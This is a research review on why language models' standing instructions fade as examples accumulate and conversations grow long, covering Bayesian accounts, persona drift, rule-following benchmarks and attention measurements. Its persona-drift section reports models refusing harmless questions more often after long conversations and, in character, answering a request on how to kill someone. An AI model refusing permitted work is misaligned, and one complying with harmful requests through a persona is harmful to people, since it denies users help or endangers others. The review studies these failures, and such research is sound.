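Bertsch and colleagues gave two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, up to 3,000 examples of a task with 151 categories. Both models' performance levelled off fairly early, and part of their improvement came from learning which category names were valid.

Bertsch and colleagues think that large numbers of examples help mainly because the model can find a few that resemble the new question. Their evidence is that accuracy stayed nearly the same when they let each example attend only to nearby examples but let the test question attend to all of them. If they are right, a behaviour such as replying in French should need far fewer examples than a task with 151 categories, because every French reply demonstrates the same rule.

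*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also found that accuracy rose with the number of examples, over a smaller range. It tested Qwen3-VL models on questions about images, including images that conflicted with the answer their training favoured. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

A model can use examples less efficiently as their number grows, even while more examples still help. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict points on a curve from noisy examples. The transformers needed about as many examples as the best possible predictor to reach a low standard of accuracy, but often about 1.5 times as many to reach a high standard. Joo and Klabjan argue that this inefficiency is inherent to in-context learning,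 but their experiments used one artificial task and at most 100 examples.

The order of examples also matters, although the belief-dynamics equation includes only their number. Bertsch and colleagues found that randomly reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reordering 10. Grouping the examples by category was much more harmful, lowering accuracy by 25.7 percentage points with 1,169 examples of the 151-category task.

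Recent examples can influence a model more than older ones. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a sequence of 100 coin flips, the first 50 from a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time and the last 50 from one that landed on heads 25% of the time. They estimated that with each new flip, an earlier flip kept 88% of its weight in Llama-3.1-8B and 47% in the chat-trained version. A flip ten places back therefore has about 28% of the newest flip's weight in the first model and less than a thousandth in the second.

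This discount differs from *α* in the belief-dynamics equation, which makes each new example add less as examples accumulate. In Gupta and colleagues' model, old examples lose weight as newer ones arrive, so a long run of identical examples has a maximum total effect, and a few recent replies can outweigh a much longer history. However, the coin changed halfway through, so the estimates may overstate how quickly models discount earlier examples in a steady conversation.

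Larger models don't always come closer to the Bayesian answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, one coin flip per turn for 100 turns. The smaller models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones frequently became too confident. Small models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips were all in one prompt, so the effect of examples depends partly on whether they are spread over several turns.

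### Where a system prompt fits

Bigelow and colleagues shifted the starting point with steering and did not test system prompts. It is tempting to treat a system prompt as another way of changing *b*, but that is an extension of their model and not one of their results. On the Bayesian account, a system prompt is text in the context and therefore evidence, just as the examples are. It would contribute its own amount, *s*, to the log odds:

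log odds = *b* + *s* + *γN*^(1−*α*) if the examples agree with the instruction

log odds = *b* + *s* − *γN*^(1−*α*) if they contradict it

An instruction that a user gives once would have its own value of *s*. In either case the context contains only one copy of the instruction, so *s* doesn't grow over the conversation as the effect of examples does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's log odds of replying in French are −4 without an instruction, and that a system prompt adds 8. The probability of French starts at 98%. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5 as before, it falls to 50% after 16 English replies and 12% after 36. The instruction still adds 8 to the log odds at that point, but the English replies and the low starting odds together outweigh it. Without the instruction, the probability would be below 0.01%.

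An experimenter could test this by running the same transcripts with and without the instruction. If contrary examples merely outweigh the instruction, the gap in log odds between the two runs should stay the same as examples accumulate, even though the gap in probability shrinks. Neutral text should make no difference. A competing explanation is that added text of any kind weakens an instruction by drawing attention away from it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) found that extra attention to the instruction improved compliance.

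Adding the two effects may describe a model's behaviour without describing the mechanism. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models use partly different attention heads to infer a task from instructions and from examples. The two processes may well also respond differently to distance or training.

### When examples cast doubt on an instruction

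The simple sum also assumes that examples don't affect how much the model relies on the instruction. But a transcript full of English replies could be evidence that the request for French is out of date or was never meant for this conversation. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model. It measures the value of a written description as the number of examples that would improve predictions by the same amount.

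In one case, the task has five unknown numbers, and a precise description that is certain to apply is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, its value falls to 4.7 examples, and making it more precise hardly helps. After 100 examples, the predictor can check whether the description fits, and the description's value rises to 83.5 examples. On this analysis, contrary examples can reduce the weight of an instruction as well as compete with it, and the gap in log odds would not stay constant.

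Whether language models use descriptions in this way depends heavily on reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to predict the next number in a series, and told them in one sentence where the average was likely to lie. The most precise version of this sentence would help an ideal Bayesian predictor as much as 34.6 examples. Five of the models could run without reasoning, and when they did, each got less than a third of that benefit. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal predictor.

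The researchers then told three models that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, which reduced its value for the ideal predictor to 5.0 examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal predictor. Without reasoning, their value was only about 1 example, because they made little use of the examples to judge whether the sentence was wrong.

In an earlier study, Gupta and colleagues told models with at most 12 billion parameters how often a coin landed on heads. Models without chat training generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the prompt stated. Chat-trained models did better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing the models just three flips improved their predictions significantly. Gupta and colleagues concluded that examples outweigh explicit statements, but Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest this is much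 less true of recent models when they reason.

Both experiments used statements of fact, whereas most system prompts give instructions. A description that says a series averages 510 is probably wrong if the numbers are all near 300, but a developer's request for French may still be valid after the assistant has replied in English 20 times. A model that has learned to prioritize system instructions could treat the English replies as mistakes to correct. The Bayesian account is compatible with this, since training can change what a model infers from the replies, but predicting the outcome would still require a measurement.

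### Experiments that combine instructions and examples

Measuring how many examples it takes to change a behaviour requires varying both the system prompt and the number of examples that support or contradict it. Some experiments do only part of this. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, tested system prompts and examples separately. A system prompt that named and described the character produced the right identity in 100% of replies, compared with 50.4% for 32 biographical facts with an empty system prompt. However, only the system prompt gave the character's name.

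*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used a persona description either alone or followed in the same context by 8, 16 or 32 example replies. All the examples agreed with the description, so the design can't show how many contrary replies would override it.

*IHEval* (2025) comes closer. It puts formatting rules in the system message and adds an earlier turn that sometimes conflicts with them. The score for following the rules was 83.5 with no earlier turn, 79.6 after a turn that didn't conflict, 68.9 when part of the turn conflicted, and 59.5 when more of it did. The conflict therefore lowered compliance much more than the extra turn itself. But one turn is too short to test the effect of a long context, and some of the conflict came from a user's instruction rather than an example.

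In another experiment, *IHDec* (2026) replaced the assistant's earlier replies with two alternative sets, one of which was written as if the user had never contradicted the system prompt. Compliance with the system prompt was higher with either set than with the original replies. The paper's explanation is that models copy patterns in earlier replies, and that this copying can override the priority of the system message. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that software agents also tend to imitate their own earlier actions.

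The probabilities that models assign to text also provide some evidence. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) took a reply written in character and measured how predictable each token was under two system prompts, the original role prompt and "You are a helpful assistant". The reply was at first much less predictable under the generic prompt, but the difference shrank as more of the reply entered the context. One would expect this if the reply itself gradually supplied evidence for the role. The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative.

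Models sometimes follow a new instruction even after a long context that conflicts with it. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) gave models a new instruction after 20,000 tokens of conflicting text. When the instruction was to break an established pattern, seven versions of the model, each trained by a different method, complied in 90% to 100% of cases. In another category, compliance was only 60% for one version of the paper's own method and 25% for ordinary fine-tuning.

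In these tests the instruction came after the contrary text, so it had the advantage of being recent. The Bayesian account suggests that success rates were also high because English replies written before anyone asked for French, unlike those written afterwards, are not evidence that the assistant ignores such requests. Twenty contrary examples could therefore have much less effect on an instruction that follows them than on a system prompt that precedes them.

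## How well standing instructions hold in long conversations

A developer who puts "Always reply in French" in a system prompt wants the fiftieth reply in French as well as the first. Four recent tests of whether such instructions last have results that seem to conflict. In one, characters assigned by a system message began to fade within seven exchanges. In another, compliance with a single rule from the user fell by an average of 26 percentage points over 50 turns. In a third, Mistral Large 3 increasingly ignored a ban on bullet points but always included a required incident number. In the fourth, seven models followed instructions about as well at turn 12 as at turn 3.

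The tests differ in who gives the instruction, what it requires, how much text follows it and which models they use. Some measure conversation length in rounds and others in turns, but both terms mean one user message and the reply to it.

### Personas over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a system message that assigned one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt or the computer HAL 9000. The message described the character and told the model to stay in character and not reveal that it was an AI. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, which had 4 to 49 billion parameters. Each model also ran without a persona to show its default behaviour.

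The researchers held two kinds of conversation with each model, both 102 rounds long. In the interviews, the user asked about things like the character's childhood, values and favourite book. In the task conversations, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. A second language model rated the replies on a five-point scale for how well they reflected the character's knowledge, matched the character's style and avoided out-of-character remarks.

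Holding a new conversation for every test question would have been impractical, so the researchers cut each finished conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full text, and added questions from standard tests at each point. The model answered each question as if it were the user's next message.

All three ratings fell over the conversations. In the task conversations they were detectably lower from round 7 and never recovered, while in the interviews they were detectably lower only in the final rounds. Each model's longest conversation had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within the model's context window, so the system message remained in context throughout.

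The researchers still found a gap between the two kinds of conversation at equal token counts, so length can't be the whole cause. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that task requests make the model depart from its persona. The model's own replies may add to this. An interview answer gives the model another example of the character speaking, but a recipe may read much as it would without a persona, so it gives an example of the model's default voice.

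The models also moved consistently towards their default behaviour. On questions about personality, their answers became less like the character's profile and more like those of the same model with no persona. The researchers then looked for words that distinguished persona replies from default ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Magnificent" was typical of the persona and "As an AI" of the default. As the conversations went on, words typical of the personas became rarer and those typical of the default became more common. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished persona replies from default ones.

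This return to the default affected how often models refused unsafe requests. With no conversation history, models with a persona were more likely than the default to comply with harmful requests, but across the models, refusals rose towards the default rate as the conversations went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered in character when asked how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds.

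The fading persona can't fully explain the rise in refusals, because refusals rose more in the interviews, where the personas lasted better. After long interviews the models also refused more harmless questions, including one about staging a massacre for a TV show. They had already refused harmless questions more often than the default, so this moved them further from the default. Long conversations in character seem to make these models more cautious, separately from any loss of the character.

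Larger models lost less of their personas, but the loss was still detectable in the largest ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Rules kept, replaced and added over fifty turns

A persona affects almost everything in a reply, so a judge has to decide how much of the persona remains. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested narrower rules that a reply either follows or breaks. They took 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, including "Don't use the word 'and'", "Include rhymes" and "Respond in Azerbaijani language". They removed any rule that models tended to satisfy without being asked.

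The user states the rule in an ordinary message, with wording such as "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule", and then asks 50 everyday questions. The test has five versions, called regimes. It was run on eleven models, and a judge model checked each reply. Accuracy at a given turn is the percentage of replies that satisfy every rule then in force. The table shows the change in accuracy between turns 1 and 50, in percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best overall results.

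| Regime | Average change | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, stated at turn 1 | −26.1 | −10.5 | −4.5 to −54.5 |
| Three rules, stated at turn 1 | −37.5 | −24.4 | −16.5 to −62.0 |
| One rule, replaced every 10 turns | −22.7 | −11.5 | −7.5 to −45.5 |
| One rule, with another added at turns 11 and 21 | −65.4 | −40.0 | −40.0 to −93.5 |
| Random mix of additions and replacements | −27.2 | −9.0 | −9.0 to −48.0 |

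Gemini's accuracy at turn 50 was below 60% both when it got three rules at once and when the rules accumulated. In the random mix, Gemini and Qwen3-235B stayed above 70% throughout, while most of the other models were below 60% by the end.

The larger drop with three rules could occur even if the rules don't interfere with one another. If compliance with each rule falls from 90% to 64% and failures are independent, the chance of satisfying all three falls from 73% to 26%. That is a drop of 47 points, compared with 26 for each rule.

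Adding rules one at a time seems to cause additional errors. Once all three rules were in force, accuracy was lower than when the user had stated them all at the start, even though the user had stated two of them more recently. Earlier replies may be part of the reason, since they are examples of following only some of the current rules.

A long context doesn't by itself stop models from following a rule. The best evidence comes from the replacement regime, in which the user told the model every ten turns to forget the old rule and follow a new one. Average accuracy then returned to its level at turn 1, even at turn 41, when the context already held 40 turns of text. Accuracy fell in the turns after the user stated each rule. Most of the earlier replies presumably broke the new rule, since the researchers had chosen rules that models rarely follow by default, but these replies did little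 harm when the instruction came after them. They may have had a delayed effect, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after turn 1.

Some conversations outgrew the model's context window, and the software then removed the oldest text, which could include a rule from turn 1. The risk was highest for gpt-oss-120b, whose one-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. Its 35.5-point drop there may therefore come partly from conversations that had lost the rule. But it also fell 41 points in the random mix, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old. Gemini's window holds more than a million tokens, so missing text can't explain its losses.

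### Required and forbidden outputs

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared rules that require a model to include something with rules that forbid something, in 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the model investigated a simulated software failure, using tools to read files and run commands.

The rules that Gamage describes as system-prompt instructions were in a policy file, not in the system prompt. At turn 2 the user told the model to read the file and acknowledge its contents, so the rules arrived as tool output. Under OpenAI's order of roles, they would get their authority only from the user's request to acknowledge them. The results may not apply to the same rules in a system prompt.

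In each trial, the user made a few specific requests, repeatedly told the model to continue, and then asked for a detailed report on the incident. The user asked for the report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, with 30 trials for each, and a program checked it against all eight rules. The table shows the percentage of Mistral Large 3's reports that followed each rule.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
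|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit marker | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 100 |

Gamage's main result, that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, covers only the ban on bullet points. Average compliance with all five prohibitions fell from 95% to 80% over the same turns, and to 71% by turn 25. The bans on bullet points and code blocks account for most of that decline.

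Gamage recorded results for each rule in three other models:

- **Qwen 3.5 397B** followed the ban on bullet points in 60% of reports at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It always included the incident number, but it wrote the required audit marker in fewer than half of its reports at every length.
- **Nemotron 120B** had no steady trend for bullet points. Its compliance was 77% at turn 5, 43% at turn 10 and 63% at turn 25. It got better at including the incident number, which rose from 37% to 100%.
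- **Gemma 4 31B** broke no rule in 178 trials.

For the remaining eight models, Gamage gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25, this share rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku. It fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every report at every conversation length. Most of these percentages come from about 30 trials, so the standard error can be as high as nine points, and the rise from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance.

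Gamage attributes the decline mainly to attention. To follow a prohibition, a model has to suppress something it would otherwise write, and the policy file receives a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows. Required outputs are easier to maintain because the model can copy them from its earlier replies. Gamage didn't measure attention and acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

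The earlier replies alone might produce the asymmetry. On the Bayesian account, a few replies that begin with "STATUS:" are strong evidence that the next one should too, because models almost never begin that way by default. A reply without bullet points is only weak evidence for a ban on them, because many ordinary replies have none, and a single reply with bullet points is evidence against a ban. Nemotron's improvement on the incident number fits this account. Gamage suggests giving the model a history of faultless replies and asking for the report at a late turn, which would help settle the matter.

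Gamage also tested whether extra text makes compliance worse. Some trials included about 10,000 extra tokens describing cloud-computing tools, and others included at least as much text describing only neutral monitoring tools. The neutral text had 38% of the effect of the cloud-computing text in Gemini 2.5 Flash and no effect in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the text seems to matter more than its length.

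However, only these two models received the neutral text, and neither has results for individual rules. The comparison therefore can't explain why Mistral and Qwen stopped following the ban on bullet points. Mistral stopped following it even without the extra text, which wasn't used in any of the trials in the table.

Whether a rule requires or forbids something may matter less than how much it conflicts with the task. Incident reports lend themselves to bullet points and code blocks, but they are easy to write without "however". Mistral's compliance fell most for the prohibitions that conflicted most with the task. Every trial included the policy file, so the trials did not measure how often each model would break each rule without it. The categories also overlap, because the bullet-point rule, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", both requires and forbids something.

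Models don't always keep producing required outputs, either. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code became less likely to add its required comment as it wrote more functions. *SEQUOR* includes both required and forbidden outputs in a much larger set of rules, but the paper doesn't report their results separately, so we can't tell whether the asymmetry holds there.

### Stating a rule and obeying it

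When a model breaks a rule, it may have lost access to the rule, or it may still be able to state the rule but not apply it. Zhu and Yuan designed a benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, to tell these cases apart. Their method, called a forked recall test, uses two copies of the conversation. In one copy, the user makes an ordinary request and a judge model checks the reply, while in the other, the user asks the model to list its current instructions.

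Each conversation has one standing instruction, which may be a numerical limit, a format, a persona, a fact to remember or a conditional rule. In the paper's main text the user states the instruction, but an appendix puts it in a system prompt, so it is unclear which role gave it. Later questions stay on topic without repeating the instruction. Some make it harder to follow, such as a request to explain the pros and cons of several approaches when every reply must have exactly three bullet points.

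A reply counted as a success only if it satisfied both the rule and the immediate request. Across seven models, the average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3, 91.9% at turn 5, 90.7% at turn 7, 91.4% at turn 10 and 90.0% at turn 12.

| Model | Overall | Turn 3 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% |
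| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% |

Each model gave 25 replies at each turn, so one reply changes a model's score by four points. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average rises from 95.3% at turn 3 to 96.0% at turn 12. Gemini's score fell by ten points, but it was already failing more than a third of the time at turn 3, so most of its failures at turn 12 aren't due to decay over the conversation.

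In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could state the rule when asked. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, and among the other 32 the share was 84.4%. Zhu and Yuan conclude that when models fail, they usually remember the rule but don't apply it.

That share may be too high, because a reply could also fail by handling the immediate request badly. In a smaller check, Zhu and Yuan scored the request and the rule separately for 70 replies. Thirty replies failed the combined test, but 17 of those had followed the rule. If the main set of failures has a similar mix, many of the replies counted as "recalled but violated" followed the rule.

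Recall also followed a different pattern in the smaller check. The model could state the rule in only three of the 13 cases where it broke it. In ten other cases, it followed the rule but didn't state it when asked. Most of these failures came from two models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the rule in one of ten tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In one example, Claude followed the rule but refused to state it. The recall question asks for all the instructions the model has received, which may look like an attempt to extract a confidential system prompt. A model can therefore fail this test by refusing to answer, even if it remembers the rule.

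An additional test gives better evidence for the gap. It tested six models, excluding Gemini, on numerical, format and logical rules and used a program to check compliance. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. In all seven failures at turn 50, the model could state the rule. Five of them involved counting something in the reply, such as its words. Models may find such rules hard at any turn, so the long conversation may not have caused these five failures.

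*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) also found that recall can last. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules, followed by up to 200 turns that each contained hundreds of words of irrelevant text. The models retained the facts and instructions far better than the researchers had expected. The study was small, and most of its questions tested memory for facts, the category in which Zhu and Yuan's models did best.

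A model could correctly report that it should be replying in French and still answer the next question in English. This could happen without two separate memories in the model, because a question about its instructions directs it to the relevant text and a request for a recipe doesn't. Asking a model whether it remembers a rule is therefore a poor way for a developer to check that it will follow the rule.

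### Why the results differ

| Test | Source of the instruction | What it asks for | Length | Later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | System message | A fictional character | 102 rounds; longest conversations 60,000 to 110,000 tokens | Interview questions or unrelated tasks |
| Canaverde and colleagues | User message | One to three rules that models rarely follow by default | 50 turns; about 41,000 tokens on average with one rule | Everyday questions |
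| Gamage | File that the user tells the model to read | Three required outputs and five prohibitions | 5 to 25 turns; up to about 35,000 tokens | Requests to continue, then a long report |
| Zhu and Yuan, main test | User message or system prompt | One rule, fact or persona | 3 to 12 turns; about 2,000 tokens at the end | Related questions, some of which invite violations |

StateTrack-Bench conversations are much shorter than those in the other tests, especially when measured in tokens rather than turns. For the four models with published figures, a reply at turn 12 used between 1,700 and 2,000 tokens of input and output combined. Gamage's trials averaged 2,600 tokens at turn 5, before any extra text was added. The main StateTrack-Bench result is therefore weak evidence about conversations of 30,000 tokens.

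Zhu and Yuan's longer tests gave conflicting results, so they don't settle the question. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's score fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. In the test of six models, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turns, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score fell further than in the pilot. The six-model test had only 12 scenarios at each turn, so one reply changes a model's score by more than eight points. The pilot also covered more kinds of instruction, including personas.

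None of the four tests gives the same instruction under different role labels, so they can't show how much the label matters. The personas faded even though they were in a system message, so the system label doesn't prevent fading, but it may slow the process.

Later messages also affect how well a model keeps its persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they varied these messages while keeping the persona the same. In 71% of the persona failures that Zhu and Yuan examined in StateTrack-Bench, an emotional message from the user led the model to drop its assigned style. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote as a formal Victorian correspondent for several turns, then replied to such a message with "That's a great point! I totally agree".

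Emotional conversations can also move a model away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activity inside models during conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model given a different persona therefore typically returns to its default when the user asks for ordinary help, but models don't move toward the default in every long conversation.

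Differences between models are also large, and neither the developer nor the release date predicts them well. Among Google's models, Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points with a single rule in *SEQUOR*, while the newer Gemma 4 31B was almost perfect in Gamage's trials. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the worst model in StateTrack-Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best in *SEQUOR*. The tests are too different to show whether the smaller Gemini model is more reliable.

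Li and colleagues found substantial drift within eight rounds in 2024, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that this result came from LLaMA-2-70B in conversation with itself. Later work has found declines in other models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which studies reminders as a remedy, cites one such result across several architectures. However, the rate of decline in Llama 2 does not show how quickly current models decline.

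### Which instructions decay

An instruction is most likely to decay when it asks a model to keep doing something it wouldn't do by default, while the user's requests keep calling for the default behaviour. Examples include personas during practical tasks and a ban on bullet points in a technical report. Sets of rules that accumulate are especially likely to decay. Facts and short fixed phrases last better, although McMillan's result shows that even a fixed comment can start to disappear.

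An instruction to reply in French has features of both groups. English questions make English answers more likely, but each French reply is an obvious example for the next one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* tested this case with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in eight-turn conversations with a user who wrote in English. The French share of the model's output was 90% at the first turn and between 81% and 87% afterwards, and 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout. With only 32 conversations, a drop of this size could be due to chance. Even a very small model can therefore mostly follow an instruction over a short conversation, despite the user's contrary example.

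Models often follow standing instructions somewhat less reliably as a conversation gets longer. All 11 models in *SEQUOR* followed a single rule less often at turn 50 than at turn 1, but the loss ranged from 4.5 to 54.5 points, and several models in the other tests had no measurable decline. There is no standard number of turns after which instructions stop working, and a threshold measured for one model and one rule may be wrong for another model or rule.

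These figures also overstate the problem for system prompts in general. *SEQUOR* excluded rules that models tend to follow without being asked, and Gamage chose arbitrary formatting rules that safety training doesn't reinforce. A bank's chatbot that is told to stay polite would still be polite if it returned to its default behaviour. The bank's rule against discussing anything but banking is more likely to be broken, since a general assistant would normally answer a question about holidays.

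The newest models in these tests date from around April 2026. The models that did best were tested mostly in short conversations, so it is still uncertain how well they would follow a persona or a set of accumulated rules over 100,000 tokens. It is also unknown whether an instruction lasts longer in a system prompt than in a user's first message. An experimenter could check this by running *SEQUOR*'s one-rule test with the rule in each position.

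## Attention and activations: measurements of drift inside the model

When a model that was told to reply in French slips into English, there are two likely explanations. The growing conversation may take attention away from the instruction, weakening its effect (dilution). Or the instruction may have as much effect as before, while the effect of the English messages and replies has grown (outweighing). Either would make the model's replies drift in the same way, so researchers have also looked for evidence inside the model.

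Li and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the dilution explanation in 2024. The models they used are now very old, but later papers still cite their results as evidence about why instructions fade.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds: multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and languages. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, then talked for eight rounds, with one playing the user and the other acting as the agent under test. In one pairing, the simulated user had to respond "with lots of joy" and the agent had to reply in French. The researchers scored the agent's answer to a probe question at every round.

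Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, the agent followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more closely, but its score still fell by about 10%. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 with the instruction in the system message and again with it at the start of the user's first message, but drew no conclusion about the difference.

The agent also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages and never the instruction itself. Dilution alone can't explain this, because an agent that had simply lost its own instruction would return to its default behaviour.

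Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had an empty system prompt, and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't cause the drift. But a partner with no instruction still writes in an ordinary chatbot style, usually in English, so the content of its messages could have caused the drift.

Newer models influence one another in a similar way. In the 20-turn debates reported in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, other models became more like Claude Haiku in style, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. This evidence comes from the text of the replies, not from activity inside the models.

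### How attention share changes

Li and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring the system prompt's attention share, π(*t*), where *t* is the number of tokens in the context so far.

If an attention head spread its weight evenly over the context, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of the weight when the context held 1,000 tokens and 1% when it held 20,000. Each new token would reduce that share slightly, whoever wrote it.

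The measurements didn't match this prediction. Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of its attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's next message.

The chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which its developers had trained further with human feedback, gave the system prompt a larger share of attention than the original model did, but that share also declined.

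These measurements cover one head of a 7-billion-parameter model, while the main drift experiment used a model ten times larger. A more recent paper, *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026), averaged attention over all of a model's layers and found that the share going to any single earlier turn fell as the dialogue grew. Some decline is expected, since a head's weights always add up to one and a longer conversation divides them among more tokens. The decline alone does not show whether the model's behaviour changes.

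### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the plateaus and drops. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers assume that the system prompt's vectors all lie in a narrow cone, and that the attention heads turn any vector in the cone into another vector in the cone. Attention adds these vectors together with positive weights, and such a sum can't leave the cone. Under these assumptions, everything the model writes stays close to the directions of the system prompt.

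The user's words come from outside this process and can point in new directions, so the cone that contains the whole conversation gets wider and the original cone makes up a smaller fraction of it. In the mathematical version, the upper limit on this fraction shrinks by a constant factor with each dimension the user's text adds. Li and colleagues treat the fraction as similar to attention share, which would explain why the share drops after a user's message and not during a reply.

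The proof uses a much simpler model than a real one, with no feed-forward or normalisation layers, and it takes the model's final vector directly as the next token instead of choosing a word. One of the results also assumes that the user's tokens point in random directions, and guarantees that the cone fills the whole space after roughly four such tokens per dimension. For LLaMA2-70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, that is about 33,000 tokens, or eight times the model's context window.

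The argument also compares only the sizes of cones and doesn't derive the attention weights. It gives a possible reason for the pattern Li and colleagues measured, but it can't predict how much attention a particular system prompt will lose.

### Forcing more attention onto the system prompt

If lost attention causes drift, restoring it should help. Li and colleagues tried this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the weights in every attention head as the model runs and needs no retraining. It replaces the system prompt's share π with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *w* is the original weight of a token, its new weight is:

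- *w* × π^*k* / π for a token in the system prompt
- *w* × (1 − π^*k*) / (1 − π) for any other token

The weights still add up to one, and the proportions within each group stay the same. When *k* is 1, nothing changes, and smaller values have a stronger effect. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 20% becomes 45%, and a share of 1% becomes 10%.

The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of predictions.

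All three methods made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better, but the stronger the setting, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, the model followed its instructions at least as well with split-softmax as with either of the other methods. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in longer conversations. Split-softmax did best in the early rounds and repetition in the later ones, although repetition used up much of the context window. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

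The result shows that attention to the system prompt affects compliance, but it doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the drift. Extra attention could help an instruction compete with contrary text even if the instruction's influence had never declined.

A better test is whether the extra attention has to grow with the conversation. If drift comes from a steady loss, a boost that grows to cancel it should protect late replies better than a constant boost with the same average. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* compared the two using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to keep answering in French. At the lower of two boost strengths, the French share over the last three turns was 90% with the growing boost and 94% with the constant one. At the higher strength, the figures were 96% and 94%.

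The growing boost therefore had no clear advantage, which counts against a steady loss of attention as the main cause. But the test was small and could have missed a modest advantage.

The boost also had a side effect when the same model wrote a single long reply. The share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

### The trace of a prompt in the activations

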